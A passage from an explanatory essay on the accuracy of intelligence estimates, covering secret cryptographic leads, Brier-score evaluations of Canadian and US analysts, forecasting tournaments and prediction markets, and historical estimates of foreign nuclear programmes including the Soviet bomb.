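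The most direct public evidence that the agencies were surprised comes from Britain. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to HeadTopics. But he may have meant new to the public, and if GCHQ already knew, he could not have said so without exposing a secret. The NSA's haste is weaker evidence of surprise. VandeHei says its public warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

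In 2015 the NSA unexpectedly told American agencies and suppliers to prepare for post-quantum codes. It advised those that had not yet adopted elliptic curves, then the favoured form of public-key cryptography, not to spend heavily on doing so. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined the theories this provoked, including one that the agency had secretly found a way to break elliptic curves. The official explanation, fear of future quantum computers, was enough to account for the advice, so the advice is weak evidence that the NSA knew more than open researchers. What the agency knows but has not published remains unknown.

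The episode also changes who holds the secrets. In 1974 a result was roughly either in a classified archive or in a journal. Now some of the most advanced results may be held by companies that publish part of what they find and tell governments about some of the rest. Outsiders could at least guess that unpublished results existed. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were holding back major cryptographic results, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

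### What made the early lead possible

In 1970 governments employed most of the people who knew how to break a modern cipher. Academic cryptography barely existed, and its main annual conference began only in 1981. Some officials worried about losing this lead. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the IEEE, an engineers' professional society, that publishing papers on codes might break arms-export law. The researchers published anyway, and within about fifteen years universities had rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers.

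Cryptography was also well suited to secret research. A few mathematicians can make a major discovery with paper and a computer, so they need no factory or test site that a satellite might photograph. They also get quick, clear feedback, because an attack either recovers the message or doesn't. Both governments paid people to work on the same problems for decades without asking them for a product or a publication.

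Some other fields have met these conditions. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds American spy satellites, gave NASA two unused space telescopes it had in storage, each with a main mirror as wide as the Hubble's. Astronomers had campaigned for years for the money to build telescopes that size. The government had funded the makers of spy satellites since around 1960 and had been almost their only customer.

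A secret agency is less likely to hold a hidden lead in biology than in code-breaking. Biology's experts work in thousands of universities, hospitals and companies, and much of its progress depends on slow experiments that no single employer could monopolise. In one respect, a hidden lead is even harder to gain in AI, because companies employ many of the leading researchers and own the strongest models, and training a rival model in secret would take chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. An agency could still combine a commercial model with methods and intercepted messages that it has never released. In code-breaking, that is a more plausible source of a new hidden lead than a secret model of its own.

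Even a large lead in cryptography would be weak evidence that an agency tracks other people's work well. Cocks needed to know only about numbers, which are the same in every country. An analyst judging a foreign laboratory's progress needs facts that the laboratory may be hiding, and mathematical talent can't supply them.

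## How accurate are intelligence forecasts when they are scored?

Agencies have found it hard to score their past judgements, partly because so many were vaguely worded. Forecasts can be scored when analysts give each one a numerical probability and someone records what happened. Researchers have done this in a few places, most thoroughly in Canada, where the forecasts were more accurate than the agencies' reputation would suggest, though they covered a narrow range of questions.

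### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely will happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can be good at calibration and bad at discrimination, or the reverse.

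The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

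An analyst also gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes an event has probability p and states f, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p.

Suppose several forecasters face the same ten questions, and four of the ten events happen.

| What the forecaster says | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
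| 50% for all ten | slightly off | none | 0.25 |
| 40% for all ten | perfect | none | 0.24 |
| 70% for the four that happen, 30% for the six that do not | underconfident | perfect | 0.09 |
| 100% for four events, of which two happen, and 0% for six, of which two happen | very overconfident | slight | 0.40 |

The Brier score equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the share of events that happened. It is the score a forecaster would get by always giving o as the probability. In the example, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

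Forecasters have no control over the uncertainty component of the Brier score, and it can let a useless forecaster score well. The Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming would have earned an excellent Brier score of 0.042 if he had said 0% each time. He would have scored well because world wars rarely start, even though his forecasts did not distinguish the years when one started from the years when none did.

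### The Canadian record

Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes assessments of foreign developments for senior government officials. From 2005 to 2011, analysts in its Middle East and Africa division gave each forecast in the internal versions of their reports a probability out of ten. "Very unlikely" might be a 1 and "almost certain" a 9. Alan Barnes was already checking the forecasts against events when he met the psychologist David Mandel, who recalled in Policy Options that he offered to do the statistical analysis.

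Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, started with all 3,881 judgements that fifteen analysts had made in the reports. They excluded explanations and if-then statements, leaving 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 1,943 of them with numerical probabilities. Two experts from outside the division then checked what had happened and could give a clear yes or no in 1,562 cases. A few more exclusions reduced the final sample to 1,514. One typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

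The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, while a forecaster who always gave the average rate would have scored 0.240 on the same questions. Discrimination lowered the score from that baseline by 0.182, and calibration error raised it by only 0.016. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so the analysts did not earn their score by staying close to 50%.

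The forecasters' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The gap was wider on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy, which Mandel and Barnes took as a sign of professional caution. Mandel and Barnes tried a correction that turned 75% into 90%, 25% into 10% and 90% into 100%, and it cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they derived the correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warned other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

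Excluding forecasts that were too vague to score could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, since those forecasts may also have been worse. Mandel and Barnes checked this by counting every forecast without a number as 50%, and the Brier score rose only to 0.097.

A more serious objection is that the questions may have been easy. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) pointed out that 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. More than half the individual forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which means that the analysts were nearly certain and right. Experts rated the difficulty of each question only afterwards, when it is easy to forget that events could have turned out differently. Tetlock and Mellers also noted that the Brier score treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so an analyst whose only error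 was failing to foresee a world war would still have an excellent average.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, used a larger sample of 3,622 forecasts to test whether easy questions explained the earlier good results. This time they translated words such as "likely" into numbers, which was possible for 2,013 forecasts. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. The main judgements highlighted in the reports were as accurate as the rest. Near-certain forecasts, presumably the easy ones, discriminated less well than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if easy questions explained the results. However, the analysts' certainty is an imperfect guide to how hard a question was, and they still chose what to forecast.

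The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were worded too imprecisely to code. Even when all of them were counted as 50%, the analysts still scored well above various kinds of guesswork, but a minister would have learned little from reading one. The finished reports also left out the numbers that the analysts had assigned internally. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and confirmed both the accuracy and the underconfidence. In a new analysis, they found that much of the accuracy disappears if readers interpret the verbal terms for themselves. The Canadian scores therefore measure the accuracy of what the analysts meant, and what their readers understood was probably less accurate.

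### Officials who were far too sure

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman got almost the opposite result from a different group. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four colleges for military officers and civilian officials. Nearly three-quarters were serving in the armed forces. Participants estimated the chance that each of thirty or forty statements was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned the present, and some were forecasts.

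When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. At that rate, a 90% estimate gets an average Brier score of about 0.35, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% (lower is better). The officials' overall average was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

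Friedman's participants also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. For example, some estimated the probability that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the probability of the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. An agency that asks its analysts only whether a rival is building a certain weapon may get too many false alarms for the same reason.

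Both results can be right, because the two groups did different work. Friedman's officials worked alone and quickly, answering questions that somebody else had chosen and that were often outside their specialities. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well. Managers and colleagues checked their drafts, and the analysts had to defend each judgement to sceptical readers, which gave them reason to be cautious. They could also decline to forecast, or write "might". Friedman presents his data as a measure of officials' intuitions, which are one input to a real decision. Nobody has put the same questions to both groups, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

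Overconfidence was also easy to reduce. Participants who spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident scored 0.274 on average, better than the 0.291 of those who had not read it. Almost all of the improvement came from making less extreme estimates, and the average was still above 0.25.

### Amateurs against analysts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The agencies chose the questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. Research teams competed to get the most accurate forecasts, measured by Brier score, from volunteers recruited largely from the public. The volunteers updated their forecasts as the news changed.

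The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. Its best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's claim that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

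The project trained some volunteers for an hour in methods such as starting from how often similar events have happened. It grouped some into teams, and put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. One of its best algorithms gave more weight to people with good track records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. That last step resembles the correction that Mandel and Barnes tried, and helps for a similar reason. Each person has only some of the evidence and is properly cautious, so the average of their forecasts is too cautious.

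Tetlock and Mellers reported that their best teams of volunteers, who did not have secret government reporting, had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar time frames. The two groups answered different questions, so this does not show that they were equally good.

A closer comparison was possible because the US agencies had their own forecasting system, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened in 2010 on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a share that pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. Analysts traded points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

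The main source on how the tournament's forecasters compared with intelligence analysts is a 2015 study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, which compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of the company that grew out of the project, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. That method combined ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, and no data exist on how individual superforecasters compared with individual analysts. The company sells forecasts, so its staff had little reason to play down the result. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the famous one by the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, who wrote in November 2013 that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who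 could read intercepted messages.

Part of the gap comes from how each side combined its forecasts. The research consultancy Arb (*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, 2022) noted that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse. Markets with few traders tend to be less accurate than a well-designed weighted average. Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the scores, though several others came within 2% of it.

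A commenter on the Arb review raised a different doubt. Analysts chose which questions to trade on, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble. If so, the market's accuracy reflects what intelligence staff in general knew, which may be less than what the experts on each question knew. Even so, access to secrets gave the staff no visible advantage over the volunteers' market on questions whose answers would soon be public.

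### A disputed test of written reports

Most analysts write reports instead of trading in markets, and reports are harder to score because US ones usually express probability in words. Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to get round this in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports, each written by several agencies, and posted them as questions on the classified market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probabilities they implied.

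The average unsquared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. The market could draw on later news, but its advantage was smaller when more time had passed since publication, so newer information probably does not explain its lead. Both predicted more events than occurred. Readers judged that the reports gave 24 events roughly a 70% chance, and only eight of those happened.

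Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argued that the study had mostly measured the five readers. They gave their own forecast on each question before reading the report, then had to set that forecast aside when judging what the report implied. Mandel thought it implausible that they could do this, and found that their own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with what they said the reports implied. Readers whose own forecasts were less accurate also made the reports look less accurate.

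Mandel's reanalysis gave Brier scores of 0.188 for the market, 0.194 for the readers' own first forecasts and 0.252 for their interpretations of the reports. The five readers, working alone, had done about as well as the market. After they read the reports, their own forecasts improved to 0.150, slightly better than the market, so the reports may have contained useful information that their wording did not convey as a probability. Mandel called for trials in which analysts answer the same questions by different methods, but did not conclude that prediction markets are useless.

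His objection makes the comparison with the market unreliable, but the reports are still at fault. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. If experienced analysts disagree that much about what a report means, its forecasts are unclear, whatever its authors meant.

By Stastny and Lehner's counts, only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered 0% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.18, roughly as good as the market's. Those forecasts would not have helped a government, which reads reports partly to learn about dangers that probably won't materialise. But the result suggests that analysts who write about a danger, and colleagues who read about it, tend to overestimate its probability, as Friedman's officials did.

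### Why the agencies did not adopt the tools

The classified market had little influence on finished intelligence, and its funding ran out in 2020. One former user estimated that finished reports cited it only ten to twenty times in total. The National Intelligence Council had agreed to run it but then handed it back to IARPA, whose job is research rather than daily operations.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals about what went wrong with the forecasting tools. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics: no office was responsible for the tools, analysts gained nothing by citing them, and some managers may have feared a record of their mistakes. Fifty-six percent said that decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities, and one interviewee thought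 the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Many thought that one senior official asking to see the crowd's forecast could have changed everything. Forty-eight percent said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were, and one former analyst had thought the prediction market was just something bored colleagues did to pass the time. Only 8% said the problem was that the tools were hard to use.

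Most of the interviewees had already encountered forecasting projects, so they may have liked the tools more than most of their colleagues did. Their account still fits the agencies' wider reluctance to score their forecasts. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser rejected the common argument that scoring is impossible or unwise.

IARPA kept funding research after the tournament, and by 2019 it was running a competition to combine human and machine forecasts, according to an official biography, *Dr. Seth Goldstein* (2019). Agencies have been slower to adopt routine scoring. Friedman wrote in 2025 that most national security organisations still did not systematically collect data on their own biases, and that the idea of such feedback was new to every group he surveyed, in several countries.

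Changing the wording of forecasts would be an easy first step. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from the tournament and rounded them into the seven categories that US agencies use for terms such as "likely". Rounding consistently reduced accuracy, even on longer-range questions. The volunteers' finer distinctions therefore carried information that analysts lose when they express probabilities only in words.

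### Why the scores say little about technology

Nearly all of these questions ask whether a government, army or economy will do something within a year. Over so short a period, the safest answer is usually that things will stay as they are, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. The 2007 estimate of when Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb covered 2010 to 2015, so nobody could score it soon enough to help the analysts improve. Tetlock's earlier experts did worst on longer forecasts like this, often five years or more ahead. The US agencies avoid long-term predictions in their *Global Trends* reports because they consider such predictions practically meaningless, according to *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015).

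Forecasting technology may also require different people. The volunteers did well by following the news carefully and asking how often similar events had happened, but a new kind of machine has few precedents. Arb suggested that specialist knowledge could matter much more in machine learning, the field behind modern AI, though it gave this only a 40% probability.

The closest thing to a scored record of intelligence forecasts about a technology is a set of 199 judgements on the spread of nuclear weapons from US National Intelligence Estimates. These judgements were overconfident at first and improved over time.

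## How accurate were estimates of foreign nuclear programmes?

Those 199 judgements were about which countries would seek nuclear weapons, and they were harder to make than the Canadian forecasts. The US agencies were supposed to look ten years ahead, and the answer often depended on a decision that a foreign government had not yet made. Researchers have scored official estimates of nuclear weapons more systematically than those of any other technology, but their findings appear to conflict. One study found that American and British agencies were right more than nine times in ten, while others found that American agencies exaggerated most of the programmes they tracked.

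### American estimates from 1957 to 1966

Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined how well US agencies judged the intentions of other countries. He collected their judgements from estimates written between 1957 and 1966 and excluded 54 as too vague to test because they used words such as "could" or "might". He assigned each of the other 199 a probability based on its wording. A judgement counted as right if the agencies gave an event a probability above 50% and it happened in the period they named, or below 50% and it did not.

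By this measure the agencies were right in 156 cases, or 78%. Their accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. It stayed above 80% in 1961 and 1963, and was 89% in a similar estimate from 1974.

The counts in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* show that the agencies' calibration also improved. This table omits a few probabilities they rarely used.

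| Probability implied by the wording | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 29 of 31 (94%) |
| 95% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| 75% | 6 of 17 (35%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| 20% | 0 of 3 | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| 0% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 (9%) |

In the 1950s the agencies were wrong about more than half of the things they called certain. Even the overconfident officials whom Friedman surveyed did better. The full counts imply a Brier score of about 0.38 for 1957–58, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. For 1960–66 the implied score is about 0.12.

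Most of the early errors were false alarms. For example, the agencies wrongly expected West Germany to seek its own weapons or an independent European force, and they overrated Japan's interest in the bomb. Reducing false alarms often leads to more misses, and Miller's counts can be used to check whether that happened.

| What the country did | Agencies right, 1957–58 | Agencies right, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
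| Sought nuclear weapons | 14 of 18 (78%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Did not seek them | 7 of 25 (28%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |

The agencies became better at telling countries with nuclear programmes from those without. They recognised about the same share of real programmes in both periods, but their false alarm rate fell from 72% (18 in 25) to 8% (8 in 100).

The poor early score rests on only two years of estimates, and many of the judgements concern the same few countries. West Germany and Japan account for twenty judgements each, so one mistaken idea about either could produce several errors. A switch to easier countries does not explain the improvement. In the 1950s the agencies wrongly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each, and they did much better on the same seven in the 1960s. Vaguer language does not explain it either, since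 the share of judgements too vague to test was slightly higher in the 1950s. If half of all such judgements were counted as correct, the agencies' overall accuracy would drop from 78% to about 72%.

Scholars still disagree about which governments were seeking a bomb, and when, so Miller repeated the analysis with a different scholar's list of nuclear programmes. Overall accuracy fell to 75%, with the same jump between the 1950s and the 1960s.

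Miller compared the agencies' reasoning about West Germany and Japan in the 1960s with later histories and concluded that they were mostly right for the right reasons, rather than by luck. For example, they correctly saw that West Germany would prefer a shared force under American leadership to a bomb of its own. But they gave too much weight to West Germany's treaty commitments and to public opposition in Japan. Miller thinks the agencies had learned from their early failures.

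The agencies still had difficulty predicting timing. After allowing for differences between countries and between the two periods, Miller found that the agencies were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right when they gave a timeframe shorter than the usual ten years. Governments need these narrower estimates to decide when to act.

### Britain, the United States and the two Germanies

Miller's scores cover one country's agencies over one decade. Bollfrass compared American, British, West German and East German assessments from the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were correct "well over 90 percent of the time", with the Americans slightly ahead, and that continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The article does not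 give the number of estimates behind these percentages.

The United States did not discover Israel's secret nuclear complex at Dimona until 1960, but East and West Germany did worse. According to Bollfrass's account in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, the West German foreign intelligence service could tell the chancellor in 1974 only that Israel had produced enough plutonium after 1970 for four or five bombs. In 1985 it was still noting press reports that Israel had operational weapons and adding that it had no proof. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, got much of its information from contacts in the West German government. In 1988 East German military intelligence reported that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, but the Stasi did not believe it.

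British assessments of Israel's programme were more cautious and more useful. In 1961 the Joint Intelligence Committee saw "reason to suppose" that the programme was partly military. In 1973 it warned that Israel might be able to produce a few weapons very quickly, without testing them.

### The warning Britain promised about India

The Joint Intelligence Committee's record on India shows how hard it can be to judge whether an estimate was right. This history comes from *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021), which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina.

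In 1965 the Committee reported that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to do so, an estimate Bollfrass considers too fast. A 1969 report predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. Later that year the Committee looked more closely, found no sign of preparations for a test, and promised ministers "six months' warning of an atmospheric test" and longer warning of a full-scale underground test. India exploded its first device in May 1974, and the British agencies gave ministers no such warning.

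On a lenient reading, the Committee's forecasts were still defensible. The test came five years and four months after the first 1969 report, so the five-year forecast was literally correct. The Committee had also made an exception to its promise of a warning. It wrote that if India wanted only to show that it could set off a device, it could do so at short notice and probably hide the preparations for some time. The test arguably fits that exception, since India called it a peaceful explosion and probably could not deliver a nuclear weapon until about 1990. In December 1973, five months before the test, the Committee also wrote that India might develop "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes".

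But a minister who relied on the 1969 report would have expected some warning before the test. Bollfrass accepts that the exception arguably covered the test, but calls the Committee's reassurance unfounded.

India made its nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, although British and American analysts had assumed that it would not make one with foreign technology it had promised to use peacefully. British analysts had considered that India might evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but they cut this from the version of their assessment that they sent to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Canada.

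American agencies came closer in August 1972, when they put the odds at "roughly even" that India would hold a test within several years and label it peaceful. That was useful advice, though a 50% forecast cannot be scored as right or wrong on Miller's yes-or-no measure. American attention then shifted elsewhere, and the United States had no warning of the test either. Afterwards its agencies erred in the other direction, judging in October 1974 that India was more likely than not to build nuclear weapons and might already be doing so. India did not try to turn its device into a usable weapon during the rest of the decade.

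### The case that agencies exaggerate

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found in *Misestimation*, a 2014 journal article, that the United States had overestimated foreign nuclear programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a profile of Montgomery in the University of Chicago's magazine, the count was nine overestimates in sixteen cases, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Other scholars of American forecasting have also found a tendency to overestimate.

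North Korea is on Montgomery's list of overestimates. As relations worsened in the early 2000s, American analysts warned that it had stepped up a secret programme to enrich uranium. Montgomery argued in 2010 that this looked dubious, because North Korea had apparently received centrifuges from Pakistan but that did not prove it had a developed enrichment programme. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The visit made the earlier warnings harder to dismiss, though it did not prove that they had been right about timing or scale.

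Bollfrass, writing in 2018, treated North Korea as a typical underestimate because its weapons and missiles had advanced faster than American agencies expected. According to *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, a *New York Times* report carried by WRAL, the agencies had accurately projected the broad course of the programme for decades. Yet current and former officials ranked the agencies' failure to foresee its rapid progress in 2017 among the most significant American intelligence failures. How accurate the estimates seem therefore depends on the year and on whether the programme's direction or its speed matters more.

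### Why the scores differ

Miller graded judgements about intentions, whereas Montgomery and Mount mostly asked how far programmes had got. An agency can do well on one and badly on the other, as Britain did with Argentina. In May 1979 British intelligence found no evidence that Argentina's government intended to build a bomb. That was a fair conclusion, but the British did not know that Argentina was building a secret plant to enrich uranium. American assessments did not mention the plant until Argentina announced it in 1983, although the CIA later claimed to have known about it since 1981. A former Argentine official said that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and that the Argentines had staged a false visit with everything camouflaged.

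A list of countries that could build nuclear weapons is also a poor forecast of which ones will. According to the National Security Archive (2005), American analysts in the late 1950s rated the nuclear potential of six countries especially highly: China, France, Israel, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Only three of them built a bomb.

Bollfrass found that agencies usually described a country's existing capabilities accurately but had much more trouble predicting its progress. Many estimates of progress were too high, and the history of nuclear programmes may help explain why. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) counts seventeen determined efforts by governments to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those took about seventeen years. Hymans blames the later delays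 and failures on political leaders who interfered with their scientists. Analysts who expected later programmes to move as fast as the early ones would have predicted some bombs about a decade too early and others that were never built.

The direction of error also varied by period. In Miller's data, 18 of the 22 errors from 1957–58 were false alarms, but 13 of the 21 errors from 1960–66 were misses. This is consistent with Bollfrass's finding that underestimates predominate, which applies only from the 1960s on, though Miller's ratio is far below ten to one. Montgomery and Mount found mostly overestimates over a longer span, but their sample contained only states thought to have tried for a bomb, so it left out correct judgements that countries such as Denmark and Portugal would not.

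Scholars also count different things. Miller broke each estimate into separate judgements, while Montgomery and Mount reached a verdict on each country. In his study of India and Argentina, Bollfrass graded complete reports that agencies had written for national leaders, and a cautious report could score well. He described a 1966 American assessment of India's intentions as vague but accurate. Miller would have excluded a judgement too vague to test. Bollfrass also noted that West German reports on India contained so little analysis that there was little in them to get wrong. If he graded his wider collection in the same way, part of the American and British score of over 90% reflects caution.

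### What a constant "no" would score

Countries rarely start nuclear weapons projects. With about 150 countries over roughly 70 years, there were around 10,000 country-years in which a project could have started, and Hymans counts seventeen starts. A forecaster who predicted "no" for every country in every year would have been right 99.8% of the time but would have missed all seventeen.

Miller's sample is split much more evenly between countries that sought nuclear weapons and countries that did not, because the agencies wrote mainly about plausible candidates. Always answering "no" to whether a country was seeking weapons or would do so would have been right in 58% of the cases from 1957–58, while the agencies were right in 49%. In 1960–66, always answering "no" would have been right in 64% of cases, and the agencies were right in 87%. In those years they were also right in 43 of the 51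 cases where they answered "yes", so their accuracy did not come only from saying "no".

Bollfrass's figure of over 90% is harder to interpret without a similar baseline. If only one in ten of the estimates he studied concerned a country that was really building a bomb, an agency could have scored 90% by always saying that the country was not building one. His comparison between agencies is more informative, because British, American and German analysts often studied the same programmes and could all have used this strategy. The comparison is still imperfect, because the Americans wrote many more assessments than the Germans.

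US agencies were about as accurate on the countries that mattered most, those that eventually built nuclear weapons, as they were overall. Miller's list includes six: France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa. The agencies were right in 42 of 53 judgements about them, or 79%. They did worst on France, with two right out of four, and South Africa, with one out of three, though these are tiny samples.

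These percentage scores also give every error the same weight, regardless of its consequences. The United States discovered Dimona at least two years after Israel began building there. The historians Avner Cohen and William Burr, whom Bollfrass quotes, argue that earlier American pressure on the suppliers, France and Norway, might have stopped the project at the start. One correct judgement about Denmark would be enough to offset that error in the score.

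## Why were some weapons missed and others imagined?

Historians and official inquiries have traced large errors in four cases from the evidence to the estimate to the outcome. These cases show how agencies went wrong, which a percentage score does not. American agencies expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and then credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles it did not have. American and British agencies detected only part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In Iraq, they underestimated a real nuclear programme and, a decade later, reported weapons that did not exist.

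### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, the office that drafted America's national estimates judged that the Soviet Union might start producing an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) found that three more years of work made the estimate more precise but less accurate.

| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
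|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September the same office repeated the mid-1953 date. Burr (2009) attributes this to how little its analysts had to do with scientific intelligence.

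The analysts had almost no direct evidence, because Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on the subject and the secret police ran the programme. They reasoned instead from the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. The United States controlled nearly all the world's richest ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1% or 2%. Using pre-war geological surveys, the analysts concluded that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviets back, whatever they learned from spies or captured German scientists.

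One report should have made them doubt the surveys. In December 1946 a chemical engineer revealed that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to make uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

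In June 1947 the analysts worked out that this would supply two large plutonium reactors. They saw that their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low for such a project, but they trusted the estimate. They concluded that the programme was going badly and that the Soviets could not have a bomb before January 1950. In fact the Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who had worked on the case, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, were uncomfortable with evidence from spies.

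General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, made an even worse estimate. He predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build their own. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes what American industrialists told Groves in 1945. An official of the chemical company DuPont recalled that Soviet workers at a Moscow plant had let machinery "pound itself to death". A Union Carbide executive thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to copy one of the American uranium plants.

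DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, gave the best estimate. His company had built the American plutonium plant, and he thought the Soviets could build one in "at least four or five years" if they already had the basic plans. Soviet spies had obtained a great deal of information, and the Soviets exploded a plutonium bomb four years and three months after Carpenter spoke. Yet in 1948 Groves was still telling the public that the Soviets would need at least a decade, even with complete American blueprints. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival will do things the way one's own country did.

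Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it they might have tested a bomb in late 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953, so espionage explains only part of the error. Most people who made public forecasts at the time had no secret information, yet correctly expected the American monopoly to be short.

### How air filters found the test

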